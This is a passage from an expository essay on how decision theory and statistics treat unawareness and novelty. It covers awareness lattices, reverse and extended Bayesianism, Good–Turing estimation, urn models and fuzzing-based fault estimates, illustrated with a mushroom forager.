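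They also prove a new impossibility theorem that is harder to avoid with their own defence. It uses two common assumptions: that anyone aware of "not *p*" is aware of *p*, and that anyone aware of "*p* and *q*" is aware of each part. Suppose a person is aware of some event *E* in a single state space *S*. *E* is the same set as "*E* and *S*", so she is aware of *S*. Since *S* is the negation of the empty event, she is also aware of the empty event. The empty event is the same set as "the empty event and *F*" for any event *F*, so she is aware of every event.

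Fritz and Lederman respond that awareness of a conjunction doesn't always bring awareness of its parts. They distinguish attending to something, having the concepts needed to conceive of it, and being able to process it. A detective may have every concept he needs and still fail to attend to a dog's silence. But the forager who has never conceived of a food that reacts with wine is missing a concept, and in her case the assumption about conjunctions seems hard to deny, because anyone with the concepts for "deadly and reacts with wine" has the concepts for each half. A single state space may therefore suit lapses of attention but not missing concepts.

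### A lattice of state spaces

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; final version 2006) uses several state spaces instead of one, arranged in a lattice that orders them from richer vocabularies to poorer ones. The two concepts "deadly" and "reacts with wine" give four spaces.

| Concepts available | States in the space |
|---|---|
| Both | deadly and reacts; deadly and doesn't react; not deadly and reacts; not deadly and doesn't react |
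| "Deadly" only | deadly; not deadly |
| "Reacts with wine" only | reacts; doesn't react |
| Neither | a single blank state |

Every state in a richer space corresponds to one state in each poorer space, found by deleting the concepts that the poorer space lacks. For example, "deadly and reacts" becomes "deadly" in the space that has only that concept.

Suppose the mushroom is not deadly but does react with wine. The true state is in the richest space, but the forager considers only two states possible, "deadly" and "not deadly", and both are in the poorer space. She can't rule out either state, so she is uncertain whether the mushroom is deadly. She is unaware of the reaction because it can't be expressed in the poorer space.

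This arrangement drops the assumption of real states. In a single space, the negation of an event contains every state outside it, but in the lattice, the negation of "reacts with wine" contains only states in which the mushroom doesn't react. Wine isn't part of the forager's two states, so they belong to neither the event nor its negation.

The change blocks the proof at its third step. It is still impossible for the forager to know that she is unaware of the reaction, but the negation of this impossible event now contains only the states whose vocabulary includes wine, instead of all states. The forager doesn't know even this negation, because the states she considers possible are outside it. She can therefore be unaware of the reaction without contradiction.

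The lattice can also represent what people think about one another. Schipper gives the example of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit might lower the value by $20 and that the buyer has never thought of it. The buyer knows that an innovation might raise the value by $20 and that the owner has never thought of it. The owner reasons in a space containing only the lawsuit, and the buyer reasons in one containing only the innovation. Each thinks the other is reasoning in a space with neither. Two other models allow for missing concepts in a similar way but originally covered only one person. Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini's 1999 model pairs a full space with poorer ones, and Jing Li's 2009 model builds a person's state space from the answers to the questions that person can ask.

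The forager is unaware of the reaction, which is different from giving it a probability of zero. In Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, a person who gives an event zero probability must give its negation a probability of 1, whereas an unaware person gives no probability to either. Schipper describes a test using three contracts for the sale of a firm. The buyer bears the cost of a possible lawsuit under the first contract, and the seller bears it under the second. The third is like the second, except that the buyer pays the seller extra if there is no lawsuit.

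If the buyer doesn't care which of the first two contracts she signs, she may be certain that there will be no lawsuit, and if she doesn't care which of the last two she signs, she may be certain that there will be one. She can't be certain of both, so if she is indifferent among all three, she hasn't taken the lawsuit into account at all. The test works only as long as she overlooks the relevant clauses, and Schipper concedes that her choices reveal much less about her unawareness if reading a contract can make her aware of the lawsuit.

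### Reverse Bayesianism

Someone who acquires a new concept has to shift some probability from the old events to the newly created ones. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. As Vierø explains in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (2021), the shift is proportional, so the ratios between the old events' probabilities stay the same. The food inspector used a rule of the same form to add contaminated test strips to her hypotheses.

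Suppose the forager thinks a mushroom is edible with probability 0.8 and poisonous with probability 0.2. She then learns that some mushrooms are hallucinogenic, which she counts as a third category, and gives this possibility a probability of 0.1. She divides the remaining 0.9 between the old categories in the same ratio of 4 to 1, so edible becomes 0.72 and poisonous 0.18. This rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it reverses an ordinary Bayesian update. If she later ruled out hallucinogens, she would divide 0.72 and 0.18 by 0.9 and return to 0.8 and 0.2.

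Karni and Vierø derive this rule from axioms about choice. The decision-maker maximises expected utility at each level of awareness. Further axioms connect her choices across levels and imply that discovering something new doesn't change how she values the risks she already knew about. But the rule fixes only the ratios between the probabilities of old events, so it doesn't determine whether hallucinogenic should get 0.1 or 0.5.

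The philosopher Anna Mahtani argued in 2021 that the ratios can be ambiguous. Suppose you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you also think the singer is equally likely to be a tenant or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If you keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and give the other tenant some probability, the singer is now more likely to be a tenant than the landlord. You therefore can't preserve both of your old ratios.

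A defender of the rule could say that "Bob" and "a tenant" were two names for one old event, and that only the ratios between the old basic states should stay fixed. But you still have to decide whether the old state continues as "Bob" or as "a tenant", and your old probabilities don't determine which. Mahtani concludes that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results.

Also in 2021, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued that becoming aware of a new possibility can reasonably change the relative likelihood of two old ones. In their example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. You become convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just friends. Then someone suggests a possibility you hadn't thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This makes an affair less likely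 relative to friendship.

One possible reply is that awareness has grown and the evidence has also been reassessed, and that reverse Bayesianism governs only the growth. Suppose that before the visit you thought friendship 19 times as likely as an affair. A secret visit had a 50% chance if they were having an affair and a 0.1% chance if they were friends, so after seeing it you put the odds at about 26 to 1 in favour of an affair. Now suppose there was a 2% chance that friends would be planning a party, which would also make a secret visit 50% likely. If you redo the calculation from the original ratio of 19 to 1, the odds in favour of an affair fall to about 2.4 to 1.

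The reply preserves your original ratio between the two hypotheses, but not every old ratio. You already had a probability for "they are friends and she visits secretly", and it has risen about elevenfold relative to your probability for an affair with a secret visit. Steele and Stefánsson's objection therefore still applies to the rule if the rule covers all the events you were aware of. A defender has to limit the rule to some of those events, which is the difficulty Mahtani raised.

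### When the new concept arrives with evidence

People often learn a new concept and a fact about it at the same time. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) gives the example of a patient who thinks he has disease A with probability 1/2, and B or C with probability 1/4 each. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that tests have ruled out C2. The patient couldn't have planned for this news, because he hadn't assigned a probability to either variant.

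Piermont proposes a rule called extended Bayesianism, which works as if the patient took two steps. He first extends his old probabilities to the new concepts, for instance by giving C1 and C2 a probability of 1/8 each. He then updates in the ordinary way by removing C2 and dividing what remains by 7/8. This gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as probable as B, but it is now four times as probable as C, up from twice. Ratios can change under this rule only when the evidence rules out part of an old event, and that event can only become less probable relative to events left intact.

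The rule doesn't determine how to divide C between its variants, so different patients can reach different answers. If the evidence overlaps every old category but fully contains none of them, the patient's probabilities may change in any way, as long as whatever was impossible stays impossible. Piermont compares such evidence to a paradigm shift and thinks the rule is right to allow this freedom.

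The deadly new mushroom is a case of this kind. Suppose the forager classifies this mushroom only as edible or deadly, then learns that it belongs to a variety she had no concept of. As far as she knows, both edible and deadly mushrooms could belong to the new variety. Extended Bayesianism therefore allows her to keep the chance of death at one in a million or to raise it to nearly 100%. Even after gaining the concept she lacked, she still can't decide from her old probabilities whether to eat the mushroom.

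### Being aware that one is unaware

So far, the forager has had no reason to expect her concepts to change. But someone who has been surprised before may suspect there is more to discover, even though she can't say what. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, model this suspicion by adding one outcome, *x*, meaning "none of the above".

Karni and Vierø use the example of two medicines, each of which may succeed, fail, or have an effect that nobody has thought of, called *x*. A state specifies what each medicine would do. Each medicine has three possibilities, so there are nine states, four of which do not involve *x*. Karni and Vierø derive a probability for each state, a utility for each known outcome and a utility for *x* from a person's choices. The utility of *x* represents the person's attitude to the unknown, such as fear or excitement.

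Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. An old medicine succeeds 80% of the time and never has an unlisted effect. A new one succeeds 85% of the time, fails 10% of the time and has an unlisted effect, *x*, the other 5%. If *u* is the utility of *x*, the new medicine is worth 0.85 + 0.05*u*, which is more than the old one's 0.8 if *u* is above −1. Someone who dreads the unknown enough to put *u* below −1 will prefer the old medicine, although it succeeds less often.

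Karni and Vierø allow only bets that someone could settle. A bet that pays "something nobody has thought of" makes no sense in a state where both medicines produce familiar results, because nothing new has appeared to pay out. They also allow a person's sense of ignorance to grow or shrink. As explorers mapped the Earth, less of it remained to be discovered, whereas the discovery of DNA's structure raised new questions and suggested there was more to learn than people had thought.

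A single *x* does not distinguish between kinds of surprise. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, points out that people expect different surprises from different actions. Some people feared unknown side effects of COVID-19 vaccines, while drug companies sometimes hope for beneficial ones, such as the side effect that led to Viagra, which researchers noticed while testing sildenafil for another purpose. If a person deciding about a vaccine distinguishes a good unknown from a bad one, she has 16 states in mind where an outside observer can describe only nine. The observer can verify that something unlisted has happened, but not whether she experiences it as good or bad. An observer who assumes only one kind of unknown may wrongly think her choices are irrational.

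Separate unknowns could also help the forager and her neighbour, who had no way to divide their 1% reserve. They might expect surprises from eating strange mushrooms to be much worse than surprises from walking past them. That would favour the neighbour's policy even if neither of them had imagined the deadly variety. But they would have to supply this expectation themselves, and it would mislead them if the surprise were a blight.

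### Aversion to what one does not understand

Walker and Dietz (2018), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, consider a person who knows the range of possible payoffs but suspects that she is missing some of the causes. An oil trader can think of only two things that might affect the oil price, peace or war in the Middle East, and either is compatible with a wide range of prices. She also considers betting on a horse, Mighty Monty, who she believes will win if his tendinitis has healed and lose if it hasn't. She doesn't know whether it has healed, but she thinks she understands the bet.

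The trader would rather win $100 if the horse wins than win $100 if oil ends above $110 a barrel. She would also rather win $100 if the horse *loses* than win $100 if oil ends at or below $110. The first preference implies that she thinks the horse is more likely to win than oil is to end above $110, and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities can explain both. Her choices violate the Sure Thing Principle, one of Savage's axioms, but Walker and Dietz think she may be justified because she prefers bets she understands.

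Walker and Dietz call this attitude ignorance aversion and represent it by a function φ, which they apply to each possible payoff before averaging. A person is ignorance averse if φ is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Suppose φ is the square root. A well-understood action that pays exactly 100 scores 10. A poorly understood one that might pay 0 or 200 with equal chances scores about 7.1, the same as a certain 50. Both pay 100 on average, but the person values the second at only 50 because she can't tell what determines its payoff. Walker and Dietz suggest that a policy-maker might similarly prefer wind farms to pouring iron into the ocean to stimulate plankton, even if she expected the same net benefit from both.

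Their approach can use the ordinary tools of decision theory because it assumes the person has probabilities for the payoffs in each state she can describe. This makes it better suited to unimagined causes than to unimagined consequences. If the ocean scheme could turn out worse than anything in the assumed range of payoffs, φ would never be applied to that outcome.

### An agent that doubts its own causal models

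People may also have all the right outcomes in mind but overlook how their own actions will produce them. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, describe a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt snakes, but they breed them for the money, many of the snakes escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. His causal model, which represents how each variable depends on the others, treats breeding as irrelevant. The paper assigns him an expected utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but his actual utility with the bounty is −5.

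When his model fails, the governor adopts another one. But an ordinary learner of this type always acts as if the truth were among the models currently under consideration, however often that has proved false. Halpern and colleagues therefore add two quantities. One is a chance ξ(*a*) that action *a* will reveal something inexplicable, and the other is a value *v*\* for such a discovery. The value of an action is then

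ξ(*a*) *v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × (the action's expected value under the known models)

The known part of the formula includes the value of what an action may teach the agent for later decisions. Ignoring those later decisions, suppose the governor had set *v*\* at −5 and thought that only the bounty could surprise him. The bounty would have been worth −5ξ − (1 − ξ), which is below −2 whenever ξ is above 25%. He could have rejected it without thinking of snake breeding, by suspecting that people might respond in some way he had missed.

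A high *v*\* has the opposite effect and encourages experiments. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that prays before every dawn because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. Since the tribe never skips a day, it never sees anything that contradicts its belief. Curiosity might lead it to skip a prayer, but Halpern and colleagues note that a chance of discovery matters only when the known alternatives are poor, and the tribe is already satisfied. Their formula uses the same *v*\* for every action, so it doesn't include Vierø's distinction between good and bad unknowns.

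### The shape of ignorance and the attitude to it

A lattice of state spaces represents which concepts a person lacks and what she cannot express without them. Somebody else has to construct the lattice, because the forager can't include a space with wine in it until she has thought of the reaction. Critics of formalisation emphasise this point. The models of awareness of unawareness avoid the problem by including only what she could write down herself, which is a blank outcome with a probability and a value.

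Those two numbers describe her attitude, and theorists infer them from her choices, much as David Kreps had earlier inferred unforeseen contingencies from a person's wish to keep options open. A reckless forager and a cautious one can both satisfy every axiom while giving the blank very different probabilities and values. The models therefore describe how to act consistently on a suspicion that something is missing, but not how strong the suspicion should be. She needs evidence about how often new things turn up to judge that. Vierø notes that Schipper has since connected reverse Bayesianism with a branch of statistics that deals with categories not yet observed.

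## The view that novelty can be counted without being described

The branch of statistics that deals with unobserved categories starts by ignoring the categories' names. Suppose the forager picks 100 mushrooms and sorts them into 12 species, five of which she has found only once. She can't list the species she hasn't found, but she can ask how likely it is that the next mushroom will belong to none of her 12. She can understand that event and bet on it without knowing what the new species would be.

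*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) makes this idea precise by replacing objects with the times at which someone observes them, and grouping together the times at which the same kind of object appears. After three mushrooms there are five possible groupings, which mathematicians call partitions. All three mushrooms may match, all three may differ, or any one of them may differ from the other two. The event "the third mushroom is new" consists of {1,2}{3}, where the first two match and the third differs, and {1}{2}{3}, where all three differ. Unlike the forager's list of species, the list of partitions is complete, and she can write it out and give each partition a probability before she has seen any mushrooms or has the concept of any species.

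To make predictions, she also needs an assumption about how these probabilities are related. The usual one is exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations does not affect their joint probability. Two partitions are then equally probable if they have the same number of kinds that appear once, the same number that appear twice, and so on. For example, {1,2}{3}, {1,3}{2} and {1}{2,3} each have one kind that appears twice and one that appears once, so all three have the same probability. The assumption is reasonable if she searches the same wood in the same way throughout.

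### An urn with a black ball

Schipper describes a well-known family of such beliefs with an imaginary urn. Coloured balls stand for known kinds and black balls for novelty. The chance of drawing a ball is proportional to its weight, and at first the urn holds only one black ball, of weight θ. Whenever the forager draws a coloured ball, she puts it back with another ball of the same colour, of weight 1. Whenever she draws a black ball, she puts it back with another black ball of weight α and a ball of a new colour of weight 1 − α.

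Each draw adds a total weight of 1, so after *T* draws the urn weighs *T* + θ. If *k* kinds have appeared so far, the black balls weigh α*k* + θ. The chance that the next object is new is therefore

*P*(new) = (α*k* + θ) / (*T* + θ)

and the chance that it belongs to a known kind that has appeared *n* times is (*n* − α)/(*T* + θ). Here α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. A higher θ means that she expects more novelty at the outset, and a higher α means that each novelty does more to make her expect others. If α is 0 and θ is 1, the chance of something new is 1/(*T* + 1), a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838.

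The two parameters make a large difference even over three draws:

| Partition of the first three mushrooms | Probability if α = 0, θ = 1 | Probability if α = 0.5, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same kind | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| Each of the three partitions with one odd mushroom | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| All three different | 1/6 | 1/2 |

### The Good–Turing estimate

The urn model needs a prior assumption about novelty, but Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the chance of novelty from the data alone while breaking codes in the Second World War. According to *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Turing never published the theory but gave Good permission to do so. The total probability of all kinds not yet observed is now called the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of kinds observed exactly once, divided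 by the number of observations. For the forager this is 5/100, or 5%.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, point out that leaving out each observation in turn gives the same figure. The forager sets aside one mushroom at a time and asks whether its species would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 99. It would have been for five of the 100 mushrooms, the ones that are the only examples of their species.

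If a species has probability *p*, the chance that it appears exactly once in *n* independent draws is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all species and dividing by *n* gives the estimate's expected value, Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Since (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance of missing the species in *n* − 1 draws, this sum is also the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 draws. The estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a sample one draw smaller than the forager's, and she needn't assume anything about how many species there are or how common they are.

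The estimate can be right on average but far off in a particular case. The statistician Herbert Robbins proved that its expected squared error is at most about 1/*n*, and according to *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025), he also showed that it can be as large as 0.6/*n* when *n* is large. With 100 mushrooms, a squared error of 1/*n* corresponds to an error of 10 percentage points, twice the forager's estimate. Her error is probably smaller, because Robbins's bound also covers the least favourable wood possible.

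### Three answers from one basket

The same 100 mushrooms give very different answers under the different rules.

| Rule | Calculation | Chance that the next mushroom is new |
|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing | 5/100 | 0.05 |
| Urn with α = 0.5, θ = 1 | (0.5 × 12 + 1)/(100 + 1) | 0.069 |
| Urn with α = 0, θ = 1 | 1/(100 + 1) | 0.0099 |

The answers differ because each rule uses a different part of the record. Good–Turing uses the number of species that have appeared exactly once. The urn with α = 0.5 uses the total number of species found so far, and the urn with α = 0 uses only the number of mushrooms the forager has picked. De Morgan's rule would give her 0.0099 whether she had found one species or a hundred.

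Suppose she always leaves unfamiliar mushrooms alone, and someone offers her a guidebook that shows which of them are edible. If the chance of novelty stays roughly constant over the next 100 mushrooms, the three rules predict about five, seven and one new finds. Giving up three meals for the guidebook may be worthwhile on the first two forecasts, but not on the third.

Her record of 12 species among 100 mushrooms gives her some reason to doubt both urns. Before she picked any, the urn with α = 0 would have led her to expect about 5 species, and the urn with α = 0.5 about 21. She could instead estimate α from her data. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) does this by dividing the number of species seen once by the total number of species seen, which gives 5/12 here. If she also sets θ to 0, the urn formula becomes (5/12 × 12)/100, which is the Good–Turing estimate.

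### What Schipper proves about choice

Schipper asks what a person's choices must look like for the urn to describe her beliefs. He assumes that she maximises expected utility, and then proves that her probabilities follow the two-parameter rule if and only if her preferences among bets have four properties:

- She is indifferent between equal bets on any two partitions that exchangeability treats as equally probable.
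- She doesn't rule out any partition in advance.
- The value she places on a bet that a particular known kind comes next depends only on how often it has appeared and how many draws there have been.
- The value she places on a bet that something new comes next depends only on how many kinds have appeared and how many draws there have been.

An observer can work out her α and θ from what she would pay for two bets. Suppose the second and third mushrooms matched each other but not the first, and she values money in proportion to its amount. She would pay 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the fourth mushroom is new, and 12.5 cents for one that pays $1 if it matches the first. Then (2α + θ)/(3 + θ) = 0.5 and (1 − α)/(3 + θ) = 0.125, which gives α = 0.5 and θ = 1. So a person can have a definite probability for "something new", and an observer can measure it, even though neither can describe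 the new thing.

The theorem is also relevant to reverse Bayesianism, the rule that becoming aware of something new leaves the probability ratios of old events unchanged. Schipper shows that exchangeable beliefs can violate this rule, but the two-parameter urn always satisfies it. If one species has appeared 40 times and another 10 times, and α is 0.5, the ratio of their probabilities is 39.5 to 9.5. Drawing a new species changes the denominator of both probabilities but not their ratio.

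The urn also assigns the new species a definite probability, which reverse Bayesianism alone does not. If the forager's 101st mushroom is a new species, and α is 0.5 and θ is 1, the chance that the 102nd belongs to the same species is 0.5/102, or about 0.5%. But someone using a different α and θ would get a different figure and could satisfy all four properties equally well, so the theorem describes coherent expectations of novelty without determining which are right.

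Schipper acknowledges that the model also requires the forager to know from the beginning that there are things she is unaware of, and to believe that she would keep finding new kinds if she searched forever. Someone who thinks the wood contains only a few dozen species doesn't fit the model, but she could still use the Good–Turing estimate, which also works for a finite number of species.

### How far ahead one can count

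So far the question has been about the next observation. Planners often want to know how many new things will turn up over a longer period. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he could expect from another two years. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reproduce his records. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. Good and his colleague George Toulmin later found a remarkably simple way to calculate the answer, which is to add and subtract these numbers in turn:

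118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

To see why this works, suppose Corbet would catch a certain species λ times on average in a two-year trip. If catches are independent, the chance that he misses it on the first trip and catches it on the second is e^−λ(1 − e^−λ), which expands into e^−λ(λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …). Apart from their signs, the successive terms are the chances of catching the species exactly once, twice and three times on the first trip. Adding these up over all species gives the expected number of new species as the expected number caught once, minus the number caught twice, plus the number caught three times, and so on.

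For a second trip *t* times as long as the first, the method multiplies the number of species caught *i* times by *t*ⁱ. This causes no problem if *t* is 1 or less, but if *t* is greater than 1, the multipliers quickly become enormous as *i* rises. If Corbet had asked about four more years instead of two, the six species he had caught 15 times would have added 6 × 2¹⁵, or 196,608, to the forecast.

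Orlitsky and colleagues reduce these swings by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs. They prove that this gives reliable forecasts for periods up to roughly log *n* times as long as the original, where *n* is the number of observations, and that no method can do fundamentally better for every possible distribution. This limit is severe because log *n* grows slowly. If one ignores constant factors and accepts a typical error of a tenth of the number of new observations, a sample of 10,000 supports a forecast about twice as long as the sample, and a sample of a million only about three times as long.

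Forecasting further ahead requires an assumption about the unseen species. Eriksson, like several earlier statisticians, assumes that the probabilities of rare species follow a power law. If *S* species have appeared so far and the new search is *r* times as long as the old one, the forecast is *S*((1 + *r*)^α − 1) new species. With 12 species and α = 5/12, the forager should expect about 21 new species among her next 1,000 mushrooms. This calculation only illustrates the formula, because 100 mushrooms are far too few to show that the power law holds.

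### Why small chances of novelty are hard to learn

The bounds on the Good–Turing estimate concern absolute error, the difference between the estimate and the truth. When the missing mass is small, a tiny absolute error can still reverse a decision. The airline should load spare fuel if the chance of a shortage is above 1 in 10,000. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and the estimate is zero, the error is only a tenth of a percentage point, but the airline wrongly leaves the fuel behind. The Good–Turing estimate is zero whenever every kind in the record has appeared at least twice.

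A better estimate would have a small relative error, meaning an error that is small compared with the true value. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can guarantee this for every distribution, however much data it has. Their proof starts from two woods that are hard to tell apart. In a simplified version, one species is very common and the others come in pairs, each pair half as common as the one before. Within each pair, one species has three quarters of the pair's probability and the other one quarter, but the forager doesn't know which is the more common.

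1. Suppose she has found the common species, both members of every pair down to a certain point, one member of the next pair, and nothing rarer.
2. Call the probability of that next pair one unit. All the rarer pairs together also have a probability of one unit, since each is half as common as the one before.
3. If the member she found is the commoner of the two, she is missing a quarter of a unit from that pair and one unit from the rarer pairs, which makes 1.25 units.
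4. If the member she found is the rarer one, she is missing 1.75 units.
5. Her mushrooms are the same in both cases, so any method gives her the same estimate. The two true values differ by a ratio of 7 to 5, so the estimate must be wrong by a substantial proportion in at least one of the woods.

Mossel and Ohannessian show that such samples keep occurring with at least a small fixed probability as the sample grows. For any method, one can then build a single wood on which it fails again and again, by choosing for each pair whichever arrangement the method gets wrong. They prove a similar result for continuous quantities, such as flood height. Without further assumptions, no method can reliably estimate, to a given relative accuracy, the chance that the next flood will exceed every flood on record.

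The proof guarantees only an error of more than 0.01% with a probability of more than 0.01%, and Mossel and Ohannessian say they made no serious effort to improve these figures. The theorem shows that nobody can promise ever-increasing relative accuracy from data alone, but it doesn't show that estimates of novelty are usually out by a factor of ten.

Relative accuracy is possible under some assumptions about what the sample missed. Good–Turing achieves it if the expected number of kinds seen exactly once grows without limit as the sample grows. This happens when there are many rare kinds, as is often true of words in a language. If the probabilities of successively rarer kinds fall quickly instead, Good–Turing fails, but another method can succeed if the investigator knows the exact form of the distribution and needs to estimate only one number in it.

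### Counting undiscovered software faults

These estimates are useful in software testing, where a tester who has found no faults wants to know how strongly that suggests there are none. A common testing method is fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to the software and checks for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as a specimen and each kind of behaviour as a species. For example, two inputs belong to the same species if they take the same path through the code.

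*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a cautious way to use Good–Turing when no crash has been seen. The species include ordinary behaviour as well as crashes, because counting only crashes would give a risk of zero. A first crash would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes one can't exceed the chance that it produces new behaviour. Suppose a billion inputs have caused no crash, and ten paths have appeared exactly once. The estimated chance of new behaviour is then ten in a billion, or 1 in 100 million. This estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a fault.

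Böhme tested the approach on six security-critical open-source programs, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. He reports that the estimates had reasonably low bias and high precision, and that both improved as the number of inputs grew. This was encouraging because AFL, the fuzzer he used, doesn't draw its inputs independently. It concentrates on variations of inputs that have already produced something interesting, so later inputs depend on earlier results.

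In 2021, however, Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz reported that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for adaptive fuzzers of this type, because the chance of reaching a given fault rises as the fuzzer learns. They proposed new estimators to correct for this.

Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* that it is hard to check an estimate of how much of a large real program is reachable, because nobody knows the true answer. They plan to generate large artificial programs for which the answer is known and test 12 estimators on them. They also plan to run the estimators on 32 real programs and vary the length of time that counts as one sample, for instance from 15 minutes to an hour. This length is arbitrary, so an estimate that depends heavily on it can't be trusted.

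Even an accurate estimate covers only the kind of inputs that the fuzzer generates. An attacker who studies the code may go straight to a fault that the fuzzer would almost never reach. The number of inputs also matters. Böhme mentions a Google service that was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day across more than 50 projects. At that volume, an event with a 1 in 100 million chance per input would happen about 100,000 times a day.

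### When the world makes new kinds

All these methods assume that the process producing the observations stays the same. Suppose the forager's five single finds all came among her last ten mushrooms. She might well suspect that something in the wood had changed and that she would find many more new species. The Good–Turing estimate would still be 5%, because it assumes the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter.

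Schipper accepts this limitation. He thinks exchangeability may suit an agency that funds many similar laboratories, but he notes that an inventor might object that her discovery was unique, or that some discoveries are so radical that the world is different afterwards. He also cites a theorem by the mathematician John Kingman, which shows that an exchangeable series of observations behaves as if it came from a fixed distribution that the observer doesn't know, made up of kinds that recur and others that appear only once. A forager who keeps finding new species is therefore treated as sampling a wood that doesn't change.

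Exchangeability can also fail because discoveries arrive together. Eriksson notes that butterflies of the same species, or of species that like the same surroundings, tend to turn up on the same day. He therefore treats the days as independent instead of the butterflies. For most of his results, he still has to assume a limit on how many species can turn up at once. In his example, all the animals in a region live in a single cave, so an explorer finds either none or all of them. Years without a discovery would then be little guide to how many species remained undiscovered.

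One way to handle a changing world is to model the change. Francesca Tria, Vittorio Loreto, Vito Servedio and Steven Strogatz proposed an urn model in *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2014) in which novelties lead to further novelties, as hearing a band for the first time may lead a listener to several others. They took this idea from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's notion of the "adjacent possible". The urn starts with *N* balls, all of different colours. After each draw, one puts the ball back with ρ more balls of the same colour. If the colour is being drawn for the first time, one also adds ν + 1 balls of colours not yet in the urn.

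Each novelty uses up one undrawn colour and adds ν + 1, so after *k* novelties the urn holds *N* + ν*k* balls of undrawn colours. Since it holds *N* + ρ*T* + (ν + 1)*k* balls altogether after *T* draws, the chance of something new is

*P*(new) = (*N* + ν*k*) / (*N* + ρ*T* + (ν + 1)*k*)

The long-run behaviour depends on whether familiarity or novelty grows faster. If ν is less than ρ, the number of kinds grows roughly as *T* to the power ν/ρ, and novelties become steadily rarer. If ν is greater than ρ, novelties settle at a steady share of draws, which is about 40% when ρ = 2 and ν = 4.

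Tria and colleagues compared their model with records of words in texts, Wikipedia edits, tags on web pages, and songs played online. The number of distinct items grew as the model predicts. Related items also came in clusters, which largely disappeared when the team shuffled the records. This is evidence against exchangeability, since shuffling an exchangeable series should make no systematic difference.

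But triggering can be compatible with exchangeability. Suppose a colour drawn for the first time gets only ρ − ν − 1 extra balls instead of ρ. Every draw then adds ρ balls, and the chance of something new becomes (*N* + ν*k*)/(*N* + ρ*T*). This is the rule for the urn with the black ball, with α = ν/ρ and θ = *N*/ρ. So a process in which each novelty creates new possibilities can give the same probabilities as one in which every kind existed from the start, and nobody could tell from the counts which process produced them.

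The two accounts differ when ν is greater than ρ. In the triggering urn, new kinds then keep arriving at a steady rate and also recur, whereas under exchangeability almost all the kinds in such an endless stream would appear only once. The urn can therefore represent a world where new kinds keep appearing, which answers part of the objection. It still assumes that ν and ρ stay fixed, so it cannot predict a sudden change in the rate at which new kinds appear.

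### What counts as a kind, and what a new kind might do

To count novelties, someone must first decide which observations are of the same kind. If the forager sorts her 100 mushrooms only by whether the cap is wide or narrow and thick or thin, she has at most four kinds and has probably seen each many times. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that her next mushroom is a new kind is then zero. If she weighs each mushroom to the milligram and treats every weight as a kind, nearly all her mushrooms are unique and the estimate, calculated just as correctly, is close to 100%.

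The right classification depends on what she wants to know, so she can't get it from the statistics. If she cares about poison, she needs kinds that separate deadly mushrooms from edible ones. If a deadly variety looks just like an edible one, she would count it as another familiar mushroom. A mushroom that reacts with wine causes a similar problem, because its new property is one she has never thought to check.

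The economist Ulrich Witt criticised this approach in 2009 for covering only the mildest form of novelty, in which people know the meaning of every possible outcome beforehand. Schipper replies that nobody has to know the outcomes, since the partitions do not specify them. He agrees that the theory does not explain what a novelty means, and describes it as a theory of when novelties occur. His reply answers the charge that the method implicitly lists the unknown possibilities, but the theory gives no guidance on how to respond to a novelty.

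By the forager's earlier calculation, she should eat a new kind of mushroom only if the chance that it is deadly is below 1 in 1,001. The chance of meeting a new kind doesn't affect this calculation, so her decision should be the same whether that chance is 1%, 5% or 7%. She could estimate how likely a new kind is to be deadly from the share of her 12 known species that are, but rare species may differ from common ones in this respect too.

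A count of novelties could still help the forager and her neighbour decide, rather than guess, how much probability to set aside for things they haven't thought of. It would not help them divide that probability between a deadly new variety and a blight. A count of new mushrooms would not even include the blight, because a blight is not a kind of mushroom.

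## The view that qualitative novelty can be defined relative to an agent

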